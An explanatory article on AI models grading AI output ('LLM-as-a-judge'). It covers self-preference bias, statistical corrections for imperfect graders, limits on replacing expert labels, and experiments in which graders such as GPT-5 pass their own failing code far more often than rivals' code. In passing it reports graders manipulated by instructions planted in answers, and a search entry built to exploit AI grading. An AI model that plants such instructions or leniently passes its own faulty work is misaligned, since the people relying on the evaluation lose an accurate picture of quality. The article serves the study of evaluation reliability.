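# Human Oversight of AI Evaluation: Why AI Systems Should Not Grade Themselves, and How Organisations Build Their Own Tests

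## Who grades the work of an AI system

An evaluation of an AI system, or eval, is a repeatable test of whether the system's output meets a stated standard. A tester gives the system an input, collects the output and has it graded. For a long time a person or a simple program did the grading. Now an AI model often does it, usually a large language model (LLM), which reads and writes text. Sometimes it is the same model that produced the output. Researchers call the use of an LLM as a grader "LLM-as-a-judge", and a plainer name for the model doing the grading is "AI grader".

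The practice is common enough for governments to write guidance on it. Ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including the United States, the European Union and Japan, produced *Best Practice* (2026). It defines an automated evaluation as one scored "without direct human judgement of correctness for individual test items". People disagree about whether humans can safely give up that judgement.

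### One e-mail, graded four ways

Suppose a company sells staff-scheduling software. A clinic manager asks what it costs for 40 people and whether patient data stays in the country. An AI system drafts the reply. Its purpose is to turn such enquiries into scheduled product demonstrations while keeping to the company's style, a goal borrowed from an example in OpenAI's *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025).

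A programmed check is ordinary code that compares the price in the reply with the price list, looks for the booking link and counts the words. It costs almost nothing and gives the same result every time. It can also check facts outside the reply. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives the example of checking whether a reservation exists in the database after a flight-booking system says it has made one. But code can be too rigid and reject acceptable answers. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a set of tasks in reproducing scientific results, partly because the grading code expected "96.124991…" and rejected "96.12". After staff fixed the faults and gave the model a less restrictive software set-up, it scored 95%.

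An expert, here an experienced salesperson, reads the reply and notices that it answers the question about price but glosses over the one about patient data, which may matter most to the clinic. An expert can catch such a failure even if nobody anticipated it. But experts are slow and expensive, and a second expert may disagree.

An AI grader receives the clinic's e-mail, the draft and written instructions, and returns a verdict, usually with reasons. It handles phrasings that no programmer anticipated. But it may return a different verdict on a second run, and a fluent explanation is not evidence that an expert would agree with the verdict.

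Companies can also judge the system by business results, such as whether the manager books a demonstration. One booking is weak evidence of a good reply, since price and timing matter too, so companies run A/B tests. They send replies from one version of the system to a randomly chosen half of the enquirers and replies from another version to the rest, then compare the bookings. Anthropic notes that such a test takes days or weeks, needs enough traffic and gives little information about why one version did better. It also means that some real customers get the worse e-mail. Sales are an imperfect measure of an e-mail's quality, because a reply that promises a feature the software lacks might sell very well.

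### Three formats for an AI grader

The company can show an AI grader two drafts and ask which is better (pairwise comparison). It can show one draft and ask for a score, say from 1 to 10. Or it can give the grader a rubric, which is a written list of criteria, and have it mark each one separately. Here the criteria would be whether the reply states the right price, answers the question about data, offers a time for the demonstration, and promises nothing outside the contract.

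These formats suit different decisions. A pairwise comparison helps a company choose between two versions of its system because it shows which draft is better, but it doesn't show whether either draft is good enough to send. To decide whether to send a single e-mail, the company needs an absolute standard. A score provides one, although the difference between a 6 and a 7 may be unclear. Marking a reply item by item shows where it failed, but only for failures that somebody thought to list.

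The grading format can change which draft comes out best. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs-as-Judges*, a survey of the field, point out that an AI grader may score one output 5 and another 4, yet prefer the second when it sees them side by side. It may also rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C. The format can affect people's judgments too. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, describes a study in which attorneys' pairwise judgments recovered the intended order of quality almost perfectly, while their rubric scores barely did. An AI grader built on GPT-5.4 also matched the attorneys' orderings more closely when it compared answers in pairs.

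AI graders that compare two answers tend to favour one for its position or length. Graders that use rubrics can also be manipulated. *SoK* cites research in which instructions planted inside an answer manipulated them in 56.9% of attempts on average.

Splitting a rubric into separate questions doesn't reliably help either. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) tried both approaches on 48 biology answers that experts had already marked. They measured error as the average distance from the experts' score, where 0 is perfect agreement and 1 is the full width of the scale. Marking one item at a time cut the error from 0.263 to 0.155 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model. For the larger GPT-4.1, the error rose from 0.120 to 0.144, a difference small enough to be chance. Both models are old now, so the exact numbers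 matter less, but a company still has to test the format and the model together.

### Why AI grading became common

Programs that grade text are much older than AI graders. Two well-known ones, BLEU for translations and ROUGE for summaries, count how many words and phrases an output shares with a reference answer. This method is unreliable when there are many good answers. An excellent reply to the clinic could have almost no sentences in common with the one the sales director would have written.

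People can handle such variety, but it takes a lot of labour. At TREC, a long-running programme of search-engine tests run by the US standards agency NIST, about six contractors spend two to four weeks deciding which documents are relevant for one typical set of tasks (Soboroff, 2024, *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*).

Dev and colleagues compared the cost of human and AI grading. Office staff without advanced experience of marking essays completed eight training questions, then took about five hours each to grade 47 school essays, at $300 a person. GPT-4.1 graded 47 essays in 10 seconds for about $0.19, and its marks were slightly closer to the experts' than the staff's were. This was a small pilot with three human graders, paid at RAND's own rate of $60 an hour. At the rates of an online crowd-work platform, the $300 would fall to about $80, which is still about 400 times the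 cost of the AI grader. The comparison also leaves out the cost of the experts, who had marked the essays beforehand and whose marks were needed to check the AI grader's accuracy.

At the pace of those office workers, a thousand e-mails would take more than 100 hours to grade, or perhaps half that, since e-mails are shorter than essays. The company would have to repeat the work each time it changed the system's instructions or swapped the underlying model. Anthropic's documentation for developers recommends using many questions with somewhat less reliable automated grading over a few that people grade by hand.

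### Degrees of self-grading

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an AI grader as a model that evaluates the outputs of "other (or the same)" models. This definition covers several arrangements, and people who say AI is "marking its own homework" often don't distinguish between them.

The grader is closest to the writer when the same model does both jobs in a single conversation. The model drafts the reply to the clinic, and the user then asks it whether the reply is any good. Everything that led to the draft is still in the model's context, including any wrong assumption about what the clinic wanted.

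The company can instead open a fresh conversation and supply only the e-mail, the draft and the rubric. The model no longer sees its earlier reasoning, but it is still the same model. If its training left it with a mistaken idea of the law on patient data, it will have that idea both when it writes the draft and when it grades it.

A further step is to use a different model from the same family, meaning models from one developer that share design and training. A larger model in the family may catch errors that a smaller one makes, though it may also share some of them. The most independent model to use is an unrelated one from another developer, but even that is not fully independent, because developers train their models on much of the same public text.

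The worry about self-grading is self-preference, a grader's tendency to rate its own output higher than its quality warrants. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) lists this among the documented faults of pairwise AI graders. Shared blind spots are a separate problem, because a grader that judges its own work and others' work equally fairly could still miss the error about patient data.

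Even an unrelated AI grader can stop being independent if the company also uses it to choose the system's outputs. Say the system writes five drafts, the grader picks the best, and the company then reports that same grader's scores as proof of quality. Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, simulated this for search engines. They took the systems entered in a TREC test, reordered each one's results using the verdicts of an AI grader called Umbrela, and scored the reordered results with the same verdicts. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 this way, but between 0.68 and 0.72 by human verdicts. The reordering did improve the search results by human verdicts, so Umbrela was useful as part of the product, but its scores were no longer much use for measuring the product's quality.

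### Two different jobs for people

"Human in the loop" can refer to two jobs. One is reviewing outputs before use. For example, a salesperson reads each draft before it goes to a customer and can correct or stop it. The other is auditing the AI grader. Experts mark a sample of outputs, and the company compares their verdicts with the grader's.

If experts mark 200 past replies and reject 40, and the AI grader had passed 10 of those 40, its false pass rate (the share of unacceptable outputs that it marks as acceptable) is 25%. The company learns something about how reliable the grader will be on similar e-mails, but the audit doesn't help the customers who received the ten bad replies. Reviewing replies before they are sent protects individual customers, but it reveals little about the grader unless someone records the corrections and compares them with the grader's verdicts. A company that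 audits once a month can truthfully claim to have a human in the loop even if nobody reads any e-mail before it goes out.

In *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, Laura Dietz describes problems with two ways of auditing an AI's scores. If experts see the machine's score and correct it where necessary, their opinions tend to shift towards it. If they grade first, they avoid that influence, but the task is tiring and people tend to revise their criteria as they read. Dietz would rather have experts decide what information a good answer must contain and have the AI look for it in the text.

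Experts also need to read raw outputs, not only verdicts. The National Fair Housing Alliance, a US civil-rights group, tested whether AI models steer home buyers by race and scored the answers automatically. According to its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance* (2026), manual checks of the raw data found invented content and broken prompt templates that the scoring had missed.

### Three positions

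Some researchers hold that people must judge the work of AI systems. Clarke and Dietz write that "only humans can provide a gold standard for the evaluation of usefulness", because a search engine, like a sales reply, exists to help people get something done. Soboroff adds that no system can score better than the answer key it is measured against. If an AI model wrote the key, a system that surpasses that model will lose marks wherever its answers differ from the key. A human-written key also limits scores, but Soboroff accepts that limit because human performance is the ideal that search systems aim for. It is less clear how far this argument applies to tasks where AI already outperforms people.

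Supporters of AI grading also have data. In *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) concluded that Umbrela's verdicts could replace fully manual ones for comparing search systems, and that adding people to the process brought no obvious benefit. Soboroff is one of the co-authors, so the two sides overlap. Clarke and Dietz replied by citing an entry that a team from Clarke's university had built to exploit AI grading. It ranked fifth under the AI grader and 28th under human judges.

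The middle position is that AI may grade if experts audit it. The International Network asks evaluators to validate an AI grader against human judgements on a representative sample, and suggests using several graders or several rubrics. OpenAI wants a company's own experts to audit the grader regularly and to read the system's logs themselves. Anthropic would let human review become occasional once the grading has proved sound. Both companies sell models that do this kind of grading, which is a reason to scrutinise the claim that occasional review is enough. The middle position depends on whether an audit of last month's e-mails is still valid for next month's, after the product, the customers or the model have changed.

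A third view is that programmed checks and measured results should replace judgement, human or artificial, wherever possible. Anthropic's guide belongs here too, since it recommends code where possible, AI graders where necessary and people "judiciously". The Information's *How Companies Are Using Old-School Software to Grade AI Agents* reports on businesses that have adopted programmed checks. *LLM judges aren't the shortcut you think* (2025), an essay by a search practitioner, favours measured results. It objects that AI graders cannot tell what will engage users, but it also describes optimising for engagement alone as a nightmare. Chowdhury and Kumar, in *Why AI evals need to reflect the real world*, want evaluation to work like product testing, on a company's own workflows and with data from real users. They run organisations that provide such evaluations.

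Code and sales figures keep opinion out of the count, but someone still has to choose what to count. The International Network warns that automation can push evaluators to measure what a machine scores easily instead of what they meant to measure. For the clinic's e-mail, code can confirm the price and the calendar can confirm the demonstration, but neither would show that the reply had avoided the question about patient data.

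## What theory says about an unreliable grader

An AI grader sometimes rejects outputs that experts would accept and accepts outputs that they would reject. If we know how often it makes each mistake, we can use the pass rate it reports to calculate the true pass rate, meaning the share of outputs that experts would pass. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, which have the same problem. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI graders. The method assumes that the experts' verdicts are correct, so it doesn't account for cases where experts disagree or are wrong.

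### From the reported pass rate to the true one

Suppose the scheduling company's system has drafted 1,000 replies, of which experts would pass 700. The grader passes 95% of the good replies, which makes 665. It also passes 30% of the 300 bad ones, which makes 90. It therefore reports 755 passes, or 75.5%, although the true rate is 70%. Write $T$ for the true pass rate, $g$ for the share of good outputs that the grader passes, $f$ for its false pass rate and $R$ for the rate it reports. Then

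$$R = gT + f(1 - T)$$

Passing bad outputs raises the reported pass rate, and rejecting good ones lowers it. The net effect depends on the system, because a poor one gives the grader many chances to make the first mistake and an excellent one gives it many chances to make the second. With these error rates, the mistakes cancel out at a true pass rate of about 86%. The reported rate is too high below that point and too low above it. The grader also understates progress. If the true pass rate improved from 50% to 95%, the reported rate would rise only from 62.5% to about 92%.

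Solving the equation for $T$ gives the corrected estimate:

$$T = \frac{R - f}{g - f}$$

Here that is (0.755 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30), which is 0.70. The denominator, which statisticians call Youden's J, measures how well the grader separates good outputs from bad ones. A perfect grader has a separation of 1. A grader with a separation of 0 passes good and bad outputs equally often, so its verdicts carry no information about quality. Dividing by a small separation magnifies any error in the other numbers.

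The company doesn't know $g$ and $f$ in advance, so it has to estimate them from a calibration sample, a set of outputs that both the experts and the grader have marked.

### Two equal systems with different scores

Now suppose the company is choosing between two systems that both give good replies 70% of the time. The first runs on the same model as the grader, and the second runs on an unrelated model. The grader passes 95% of the good replies from each, but it also passes 30% of the bad replies from the first system and 10% of those from the second. The measured pass rates are therefore 75.5% and 69.5%. The six-point gap comes entirely from bad replies that the grader passed, which make up 90 of every thousand replies from the first system and 30 of every thousand from the second.

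Correcting both systems' scores with a pooled sample of expert-labelled outputs can leave both scores wrong. If the pool contains equal numbers of bad replies from each system, the estimated false pass rate is 20%, which matches neither system's actual rate.

| | Grader's own model | Unrelated model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 70% | 70% | 0 points |
| Reported by the grader | 75.5% | 69.5% | 6 points |
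| Corrected with the pooled false pass rate | 74% | 66% | 8 points |
| Corrected with each system's own false pass rate | 70% | 70% | 0 points |

The pooled correction makes the comparison worse. It subtracts the same amount from both scores, which leaves the gap unchanged, and then divides by 0.75, which widens it. Any correction that the two systems share will widen the reported gap in this way and can never close or reverse it, so each system needs its own calibration sample.

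Fiedler (2026) gives the general algebra and a real case in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with a known answer key. Gemma was right 76.6% of the time and Qwen 71.8%. The grader, Mistral Large, read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed. It accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's, so it reported 83% for Qwen and 70% for Gemma. A correction based on labels for Qwen's answers alone widened Qwen's false lead from 13 points to 33, with a 95% confidence interval of 19 to 49 points, which would have made an analyst very confident that Qwen was the better model.

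Calibrating the grader separately for each model removed the false certainty, but the same formula then gave an interval from 64 points in Qwen's favour to 53 in Gemma's. The interval was this wide because the grader's separation on Gemma's answers was only 0.09, which left little information for the correction to use. Fiedler therefore recommends reporting the separation for each system, and the difference between the two, before any corrected score. A shared correction can mislead even when that difference is small. On mathematics questions, the difference was small enough to be due to chance and the two models were practically tied, yet the shared correction still gave Qwen a 9-point lead.

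Correcting the grader for a known bias, such as a preference for long answers, could let an organisation do without expert labels, but only if length is unrelated to quality. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tests this correction on SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human scores. Longer summaries tended to be better there (correlation 0.79), and correcting for length made the grader worse at finding the best ones.

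### When a grader beats a small human sample

If the company has to pay experts for labels anyway, it could report the experts' own pass rate and drop the grader. The reason to keep the grader is precision. Experts can mark a few hundred replies, while the grader can mark all of them, so the pass rate calculated from its verdicts has much less sampling noise.

Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that shows when this pays off. Leaving out some small-sample adjustments, the 95% interval is the corrected estimate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of

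$$\frac{\dfrac{R(1-R)}{n} + (1-T)^2\,\dfrac{f(1-f)}{m_{\text{bad}}} + T^2\,\dfrac{g(1-g)}{m_{\text{good}}}}{(g-f)^2}$$

where $n$ is the number of outputs that only the grader has marked, and $m_{\text{bad}}$ and $m_{\text{good}}$ are the numbers of bad and good outputs in the calibration sample. The first term is the luck of the draw in the large batch, and it shrinks towards zero as the grader marks more. The other two come from not knowing the grader's error rates exactly, and only more expert labels can reduce them. The denominator then inflates all three if the grader separates good from bad poorly.

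Suppose that for each of the two systems, the grader marks 1,000 replies and experts label another 200 at random, about 140 good and 60 bad. The expert labels alone would give 70% plus or minus 6.4 points. Adding the grader's verdicts and applying the correction reduces the margin to 5.2 points for the unrelated model but increases it to 7.8 for the grader's own model. Unlimited grading would reduce that 7.8 only to 6.6, which is still wider than the margin from the labels alone. If the company uses this formula, it would therefore do better to ignore this grader when evaluating the grader's own model.

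Lee and colleagues tested seven AI graders on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer. None was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat the human labels alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker graders. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, the small model GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

Part of the problem is that the formula doesn't make the best use of the labels. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared it with several alternatives and found it the least precise of the valid ones. One of the best was PPI++, a version of prediction-powered inference. It starts from the experts' pass rate on the labelled sample, then adjusts for how typical that sample was, judging by the grader's verdicts. If the grader passed 73% of the labelled replies but 75.5% of the whole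 batch, the labelled ones were probably a little worse than average, so the estimate moves up. How far it moves depends on how well the grader's verdicts track the experts'. With a useless grader, the estimate stays very close to the experts' figure.

In the example, PPI++ would cut the margins to 4.0 points for the unrelated model and 4.9 for the grader's own, both narrower than the labels alone would give. Chen and colleagues found a similar advantage on Chatbot Arena votes with a tenth of the data labelled. The 90% intervals from PPI++ were 27 to 30 points wide, against 76 to 96 for the older formula. The PPI++ intervals were still wide because a tenth of the data was fewer than 50 votes. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) tested such methods on regression problems and used at least 200 expert labels, because the methods became unstable with fewer.

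Unlike PPI++, the older formula that Lee and colleagues use can still rely on an old audit when the share of bad replies changes. Suppose 70% of last month's replies were good and 85% of this month's are. PPI++ relies on the labelled sample resembling the batch, so last month's labels would skew its estimate. The older formula still works because $g$ and $f$ describe the grader's behaviour on good and bad replies separately. But the old audit becomes unreliable if the bad replies have new faults that the grader detects more or less often than the old ones. A new underlying model could easily introduce such faults, as the two-system example shows.

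### Errors that the writer and the grader share

A company can also use the grader as a filter and hold back the replies it rejects. How well this works depends on how often the writer and the grader go wrong on the same reply. If 10% of replies are wrong, a grader that misses 20% of the wrong ones lets through errors equal to 2% of all replies (0.10 × 0.20). A grader that shares the writer's blind spots and misses 70% lets through 7%.

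The grader that misses more bad drafts reports the higher pass rate. If 90% of the drafts are good and both graders pass 95% of those, the first grader reports a pass rate of 87.5% and the second reports 92.5%. A writer therefore scores higher when the grader shares more of its blind spots.

The value of a second grader also depends on independence. If two graders each independently miss 20% of errors, only 4% get past both, but if they miss the same errors, the second grader adds nothing. Real models fall somewhere in between, and finding out where takes experiments. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) proves that adding graders helps if their errors are independent given the correct verdict, and notes that graders from the same model family break this assumption. Even so, a calibrated combination of 38 graders predicted the correct verdicts slightly better than a combination of nine, one from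 each family. A grader that shares some of the others' errors adds less, but still helps, provided that human labels determine how much weight each grader gets.

The overlap is complete if the grader also chooses the outputs, as in the search systems that Clarke and Dietz simulated. If a system redrafts each reply until the grader passes it, the reported pass rate will be 100% whatever the true rate is, and every remaining mistake will be one the grader missed.

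### A limit on saving human labels

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if the grader is no more accurate than the system it grades, no unbiased statistical method can save more than half of the expert labels. An evaluation that would need 400 labels without the grader still needs at least 200 with it, however many outputs the grader marks.

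The proof has two steps. The first shows that the saving depends only on the correlation $\rho$ between the grader's verdicts and the experts'. With a grader, each expert label is worth at most $1/(1-\rho^2)$ labels without one. The second step shows that $\rho^2$ cannot exceed one half when the grader agrees with the experts no more often than the system is right. (Both rates must be at least 50%.)

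To illustrate the second step, suppose a system writes 1,000 replies and gets 100 wrong, and the grader also misjudges 100. In the best case, the grader catches all 100 bad replies and wrongly rejects 100 good ones, so half of its rejections are false alarms. Each expert label is then worth 1.8 labels used without the grader. In the worst case, the grader's 100 mistakes are the 100 bad replies, so it passes everything. It still agrees with the experts 90% of the time, but it saves no labels.

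A high agreement rate, the figure people most often quote in favour of AI graders, is weak evidence that a grader is reliable. Dorner and colleagues show that a grader with 95% agreement can misstate a system's pass rate by up to five points in either direction, and that the error can differ between systems. Without further information, its raw scores reliably rank two systems only if their true pass rates differ by more than ten points.

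The ranking can even be reversed, which makes Soboroff's warning about answer keys written by AI more precise. Suppose a model writes the key for 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. System X answers those 80 correctly and 5 more, for a true score of 85. System Y answers the same 80 correctly and 15 more, for a true score of 95. On the 20 questions where the key is wrong, a system earns a mark only by answering incorrectly, so X scores 95 against the key and Y scores 85.

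In the experiments by Dorner and colleagues, the gains were mostly smaller than the theorem allows. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and MT-Bench, a test of chatbot answers, one label combined with a grader was worth less than two labels alone in nearly every case. The exception was a leading model grading Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. These models are now old, but the theorem doesn't depend on which models are involved or on the grader being an AI. It would apply equally to poorly instructed crowdworkers.

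The result depends on its other assumptions. The experts' verdict must be a plain pass or fail, and the labelled outputs must be a simple random sample. The method must be unbiased, meaning right on average, and must treat the grader as a black box, without modelling which inputs it is more likely to grade wrongly. The limit of two also holds only while the grader is no more accurate than the system. If the grader makes a quarter as many mistakes as the system, the limit rises to eight. A company can therefore save many labels if it drafts with a small, cheap model and grades with a much stronger one, but usually not if it drafts with the strongest model available.

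One way around the theorem is to divide the outputs into groups and sample from each. Dorner and colleagues tried this and rarely gained more than a factor of two. Another way is to accept a little bias. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) start from maximum likelihood, which estimates the true failure rate and the grader's error rates by choosing the values that together make the observed verdicts most probable. With few labels, this can produce implausible error rates, so they use the labelled sample to set a range for each error rate and only allow values inside it. The ranges narrow as labels accumulate.

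On collections of toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, setting a range for the grader's error rates cut the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods such as PPI++. Setting separate ranges for outputs on which the grader was more or less confident cut it by as much as 30%, about the same gain as from adding roughly 40% more labels. But a range that excludes the true error rate causes a bias that more data will not remove. The proofs cover only fixed values for the error rates, not ranges estimated from the same labels. The ranges help most when labels are few, but they don't come close to making labels unnecessary.

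The theorem is about measuring a pass rate, and a grader that is poor at this can still be a good filter. In the best case above, the grader would have saved fewer than half of the labels in an evaluation, but as a filter it would have stopped all 100 bad replies and raised 100 false alarms.

### When checking is easier than producing

The most promising exception is a task where judging an answer is much easier than producing it. For example, it is hard to find the two prime factors of a large number but easy to check them by multiplying. Dorner and colleagues state that their limit doesn't cover such tasks, since the grader can be more accurate than the system even if both are the same model. The limit also doesn't cover tasks with enough data to train a specialised grader.

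Some office work is like this. The writer has to understand the clinic's question, find the relevant facts and put them in a sensible order, while the grader can check the price just by comparing one number with the price list. The grader may also have information the writer lacked, such as a reference answer or a rubric by an expert who knows the usual mistakes. Self-grading can work well in these cases because the grader doesn't need to repeat the reasoning that went wrong.

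The argument fails when checking requires the same knowledge as writing. If a model is wrong about the law on patient data, its false pass rate on that error will be close to 100%. Checking can even be harder than writing, for example when a reply is persuasive and its fault is an omission.

A single e-mail can contain both kinds of task. If the company measures one false pass rate for the whole e-mail, hundreds of easy checks on prices can hide the fact that the grader misses nearly every error about patient data. The company would need enough expert labels to estimate the rate for each criterion separately, and rare, serious errors take the most labels to find.

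## Experiments on AI models grading their own work

Much of the research on self-preference goes back to an experiment with news summaries. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, asked models which of two summaries was better and, separately, which one they had written. They then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own text more accurately, and the models' preference for that text rose roughly linearly with their accuracy. This suggested that models favour their own summaries because they recognise them.

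Those models are long out of date, and the measurement had a weakness that researchers are still working on. A model may prefer its own answer because that answer is better. If GPT-4 picks its own summary over one by Llama 2, a much weaker model, it is probably right. We can learn little about bias from how often a model picks its own answer unless we also know which answer was better.

### When the model's own answer is better

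*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used maths problems, multiple-choice questions and short programs, all of which have checkable answers. Eleven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families compared their own answers with those of seven other models. The study hid the models' names and presented each pair of answers in both orders to cancel out any preference for the first or second position.

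When exactly one of two answers is correct, Chen and colleagues call a model's vote for its own answer legitimate self-preference if that answer is right and harmful self-preference if it is wrong. Most self-preference in strong models was legitimate. On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B was right in 97% of the cases where it chose its own answer. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time.

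Both figures can be true because the model was seldom wrong. Suppose there are 1,000 pairs with one correct answer each, and the model wrote the correct one in 960. Suppose also that it votes for itself in 940 of those pairs and in 34 of the 40 where it was wrong. Then 940 of its 974 votes for itself are right, which is 97%, even though it chose its own answer in 85% of the pairs it got wrong. Those 34 votes would barely affect a company's estimate of its system's average quality, but a company that relied on the same model to catch bad replies would miss 34 of the 40 wrong answers.

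### Bias, or a hard question?

The 86% comes entirely from questions that the model had already got wrong. Those questions are hard for it, so it might choose badly between any two answers to them, whoever wrote them. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, built a control for this. They kept the question and the better rival answer, but replaced the grader's own losing answer with a losing answer from a different model. Self-preference is then a difference between two probabilities:

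$$\text{self-preference} = P(\text{vote for own losing answer}) - P(\text{vote for another model's losing answer})$$

If the grader falls for the other model's mistake just as often, the difference is zero and there is nothing left to call self-preference.

Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier experiments with this control, including those by Chen's and Panickssery's teams, making 37,448 comparisons in total. On average, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control. About half of the original findings remained statistically significant.

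This is the most serious challenge to the earlier evidence, but the 10.4% is easy to misread. The uncorrected figure is the chance that a grader votes for its own losing answer. A grader that tossed a coin would score 50% without favouring anyone, so any proper control would remove much of that figure. What remains also varies widely between models. On MATH500, Llama 3.2 3B voted for its own wrong answers 31% of the time and for other models' wrong answers 36% of the time, so it showed no self-preference. For Qwen2.5-72B the figures were 54% and 34%, a gap of 20 points, though based on only 20 cases. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, seven of eleven models kept a significant preference for their own wrong answers. Llama 3.3 70B had the largest, at 23 points.

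The original summarisation result held up worst. With the control in place, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were about 18 to 23 points less likely to vote for their own losing summaries than for other models' losing summaries. This doesn't prove that they were biased against their own work. Summaries have no answer key, so another AI model, GPT-5.2, decided which ones had lost. The summaries substituted for GPT-4's also came from newer models such as Llama 3.1 405B, and may have been better than GPT-4's even though they lost too. Still, the result means that the 2024 experiment is no longer good evidence of self-preference.

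If a company filters its own replies and the grader passes a false statement about patient data, the harm to the clinic is the same whether the grader favoured its own text or lacked knowledge of the law. The cause does affect the remedy, because replacing the grader won't help if the new one has the same gap in its knowledge.

### A grader that is 97% accurate and 20 times as lenient with itself

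In the experiments described so far, the grader chose between its own answer and a rival's. Using a rubric might reduce self-preference, because the grader marks one answer at a time against fixed criteria. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested this in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* with twelve models, each of which produced answers and graded those of all twelve.

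The researchers used two tests with answers that a computer can check. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems, and they used 177 of them, with 5,685 test cases. The grader judged whether a program would pass each test case, and running the program gave the true result. IFEval has 541 requests with instructions that code can verify, such as "no commas". A third test, HealthBench, has 5,000 medical conversations and 48,562 criteria that people wrote, but no answer key.

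Their measure compares false pass rates, the $f$ of the earlier formulas:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{f_{\text{own}}}{\text{average } f \text{ for unrelated models}}$$

The numerator is the share of its own failures that a grader marks as passes. The denominator is the same share for failures by models from other families, averaged over those models. A ratio of 1 means that the grader passes its own failures at the same rate as the other models' failures, and a ratio above 1 means that it passes its own at a higher rate.

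| Grader | Own failures passed (LiveCodeBench) | Unrelated models' failures passed (LiveCodeBench) | Ratio, LiveCodeBench | Ratio, IFEval | Ratio, HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 | 1.47 | 1.54 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 5.97 | 1.30 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 28.8% | 13.0% | 2.21 | 1.06 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.78 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.0% | 22.3% | 1.71 | 1.15 | 0.90 |
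| Gemma 3 4B | 13.9% | 9.0% | 1.54 | 1.03 | 1.16 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.34 | 1.12 | 0.71 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.2% | 67.8% | 1.17 | 1.05 | 0.80 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 30.4% | 28.1% | 1.08 | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.3% | 50.9% | 1.03 | 1.08 | 1.10 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 59.7% | 61.5% | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.83 | 1.30 | 1.12 |

GPT-5 was the most accurate grader of code, with 97% of its verdicts correct. Yet it wrongly passed 38% of the failures in its own programs, compared with 1.9% of the failures in unrelated models' programs. That ratio of 20 was by far the highest of any grader. These errors barely lowered its accuracy because GPT-5's programs failed only 337 of the 5,685 tests. The 128 failures it wrongly passed were only about 2% of its verdicts on its own code. The accuracy figure also averages over tens of thousands of verdicts, nearly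 all of them on other models' programs or on tests that GPT-5's own code had passed.

The ratio measures unequal treatment, so it shouldn't be read as a reliability score. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 38% of its own failures, the same share as GPT-5, but its ratio is only 1.7 because it was also lenient with other models. Gemma 3 12B has a ratio just below 1 but passes about 60% of all failures. A company that wants to know whether a model can check its own output should look at the share of its own failures that it passes. When comparing two systems, the gap between the two percentages matters more, as in the earlier example of two equally good systems with different scores.

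How many failures go undetected also depends on how often the model's code fails. If each model had checked its own code, GPT-5 would have missed failures on about 2% of the tests, and Claude Haiku 4.5, whose code failed three times as often, on about 7%.

GPT-5's mistakes may be subtler than those of weaker models, and so harder for any grader to spot. Pombal and colleagues checked this by counting only the tests that both GPT-5's program and a rival's had failed. GPT-5 was still 5.5 times as likely to wrongly pass its own program as Claude Sonnet 4.5's, and 12 times as likely to wrongly pass its own as Qwen 3 235B's. These estimates are rough, with 95% intervals of 3 to 13 and 6 to 39, and two programs can fail the same test for different reasons. But the comparison is much like the one Roytburg's team asks for, it uses newer models, and both ratios are far above 1, the value expected if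 GPT-5 graded its own and its rivals' programs alike.

The effect was much weaker on IFEval. Eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but chance could explain all but two of those. GPT-5 broke so few instructions that its ratio of 1.47 is based on 7 wrong passes out of 32. Pombal and colleagues also used IFEval to compare grading formats, with the nine models whose weights anyone can download. Graders showed clearly more self-preference when picking between two answers than when using rubrics or plain scores.

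### When no answer key exists

Researchers can't use a set of tests to check work like the reply to the clinic. They need another standard of quality, and they have mostly used more AI graders because experts are expensive.

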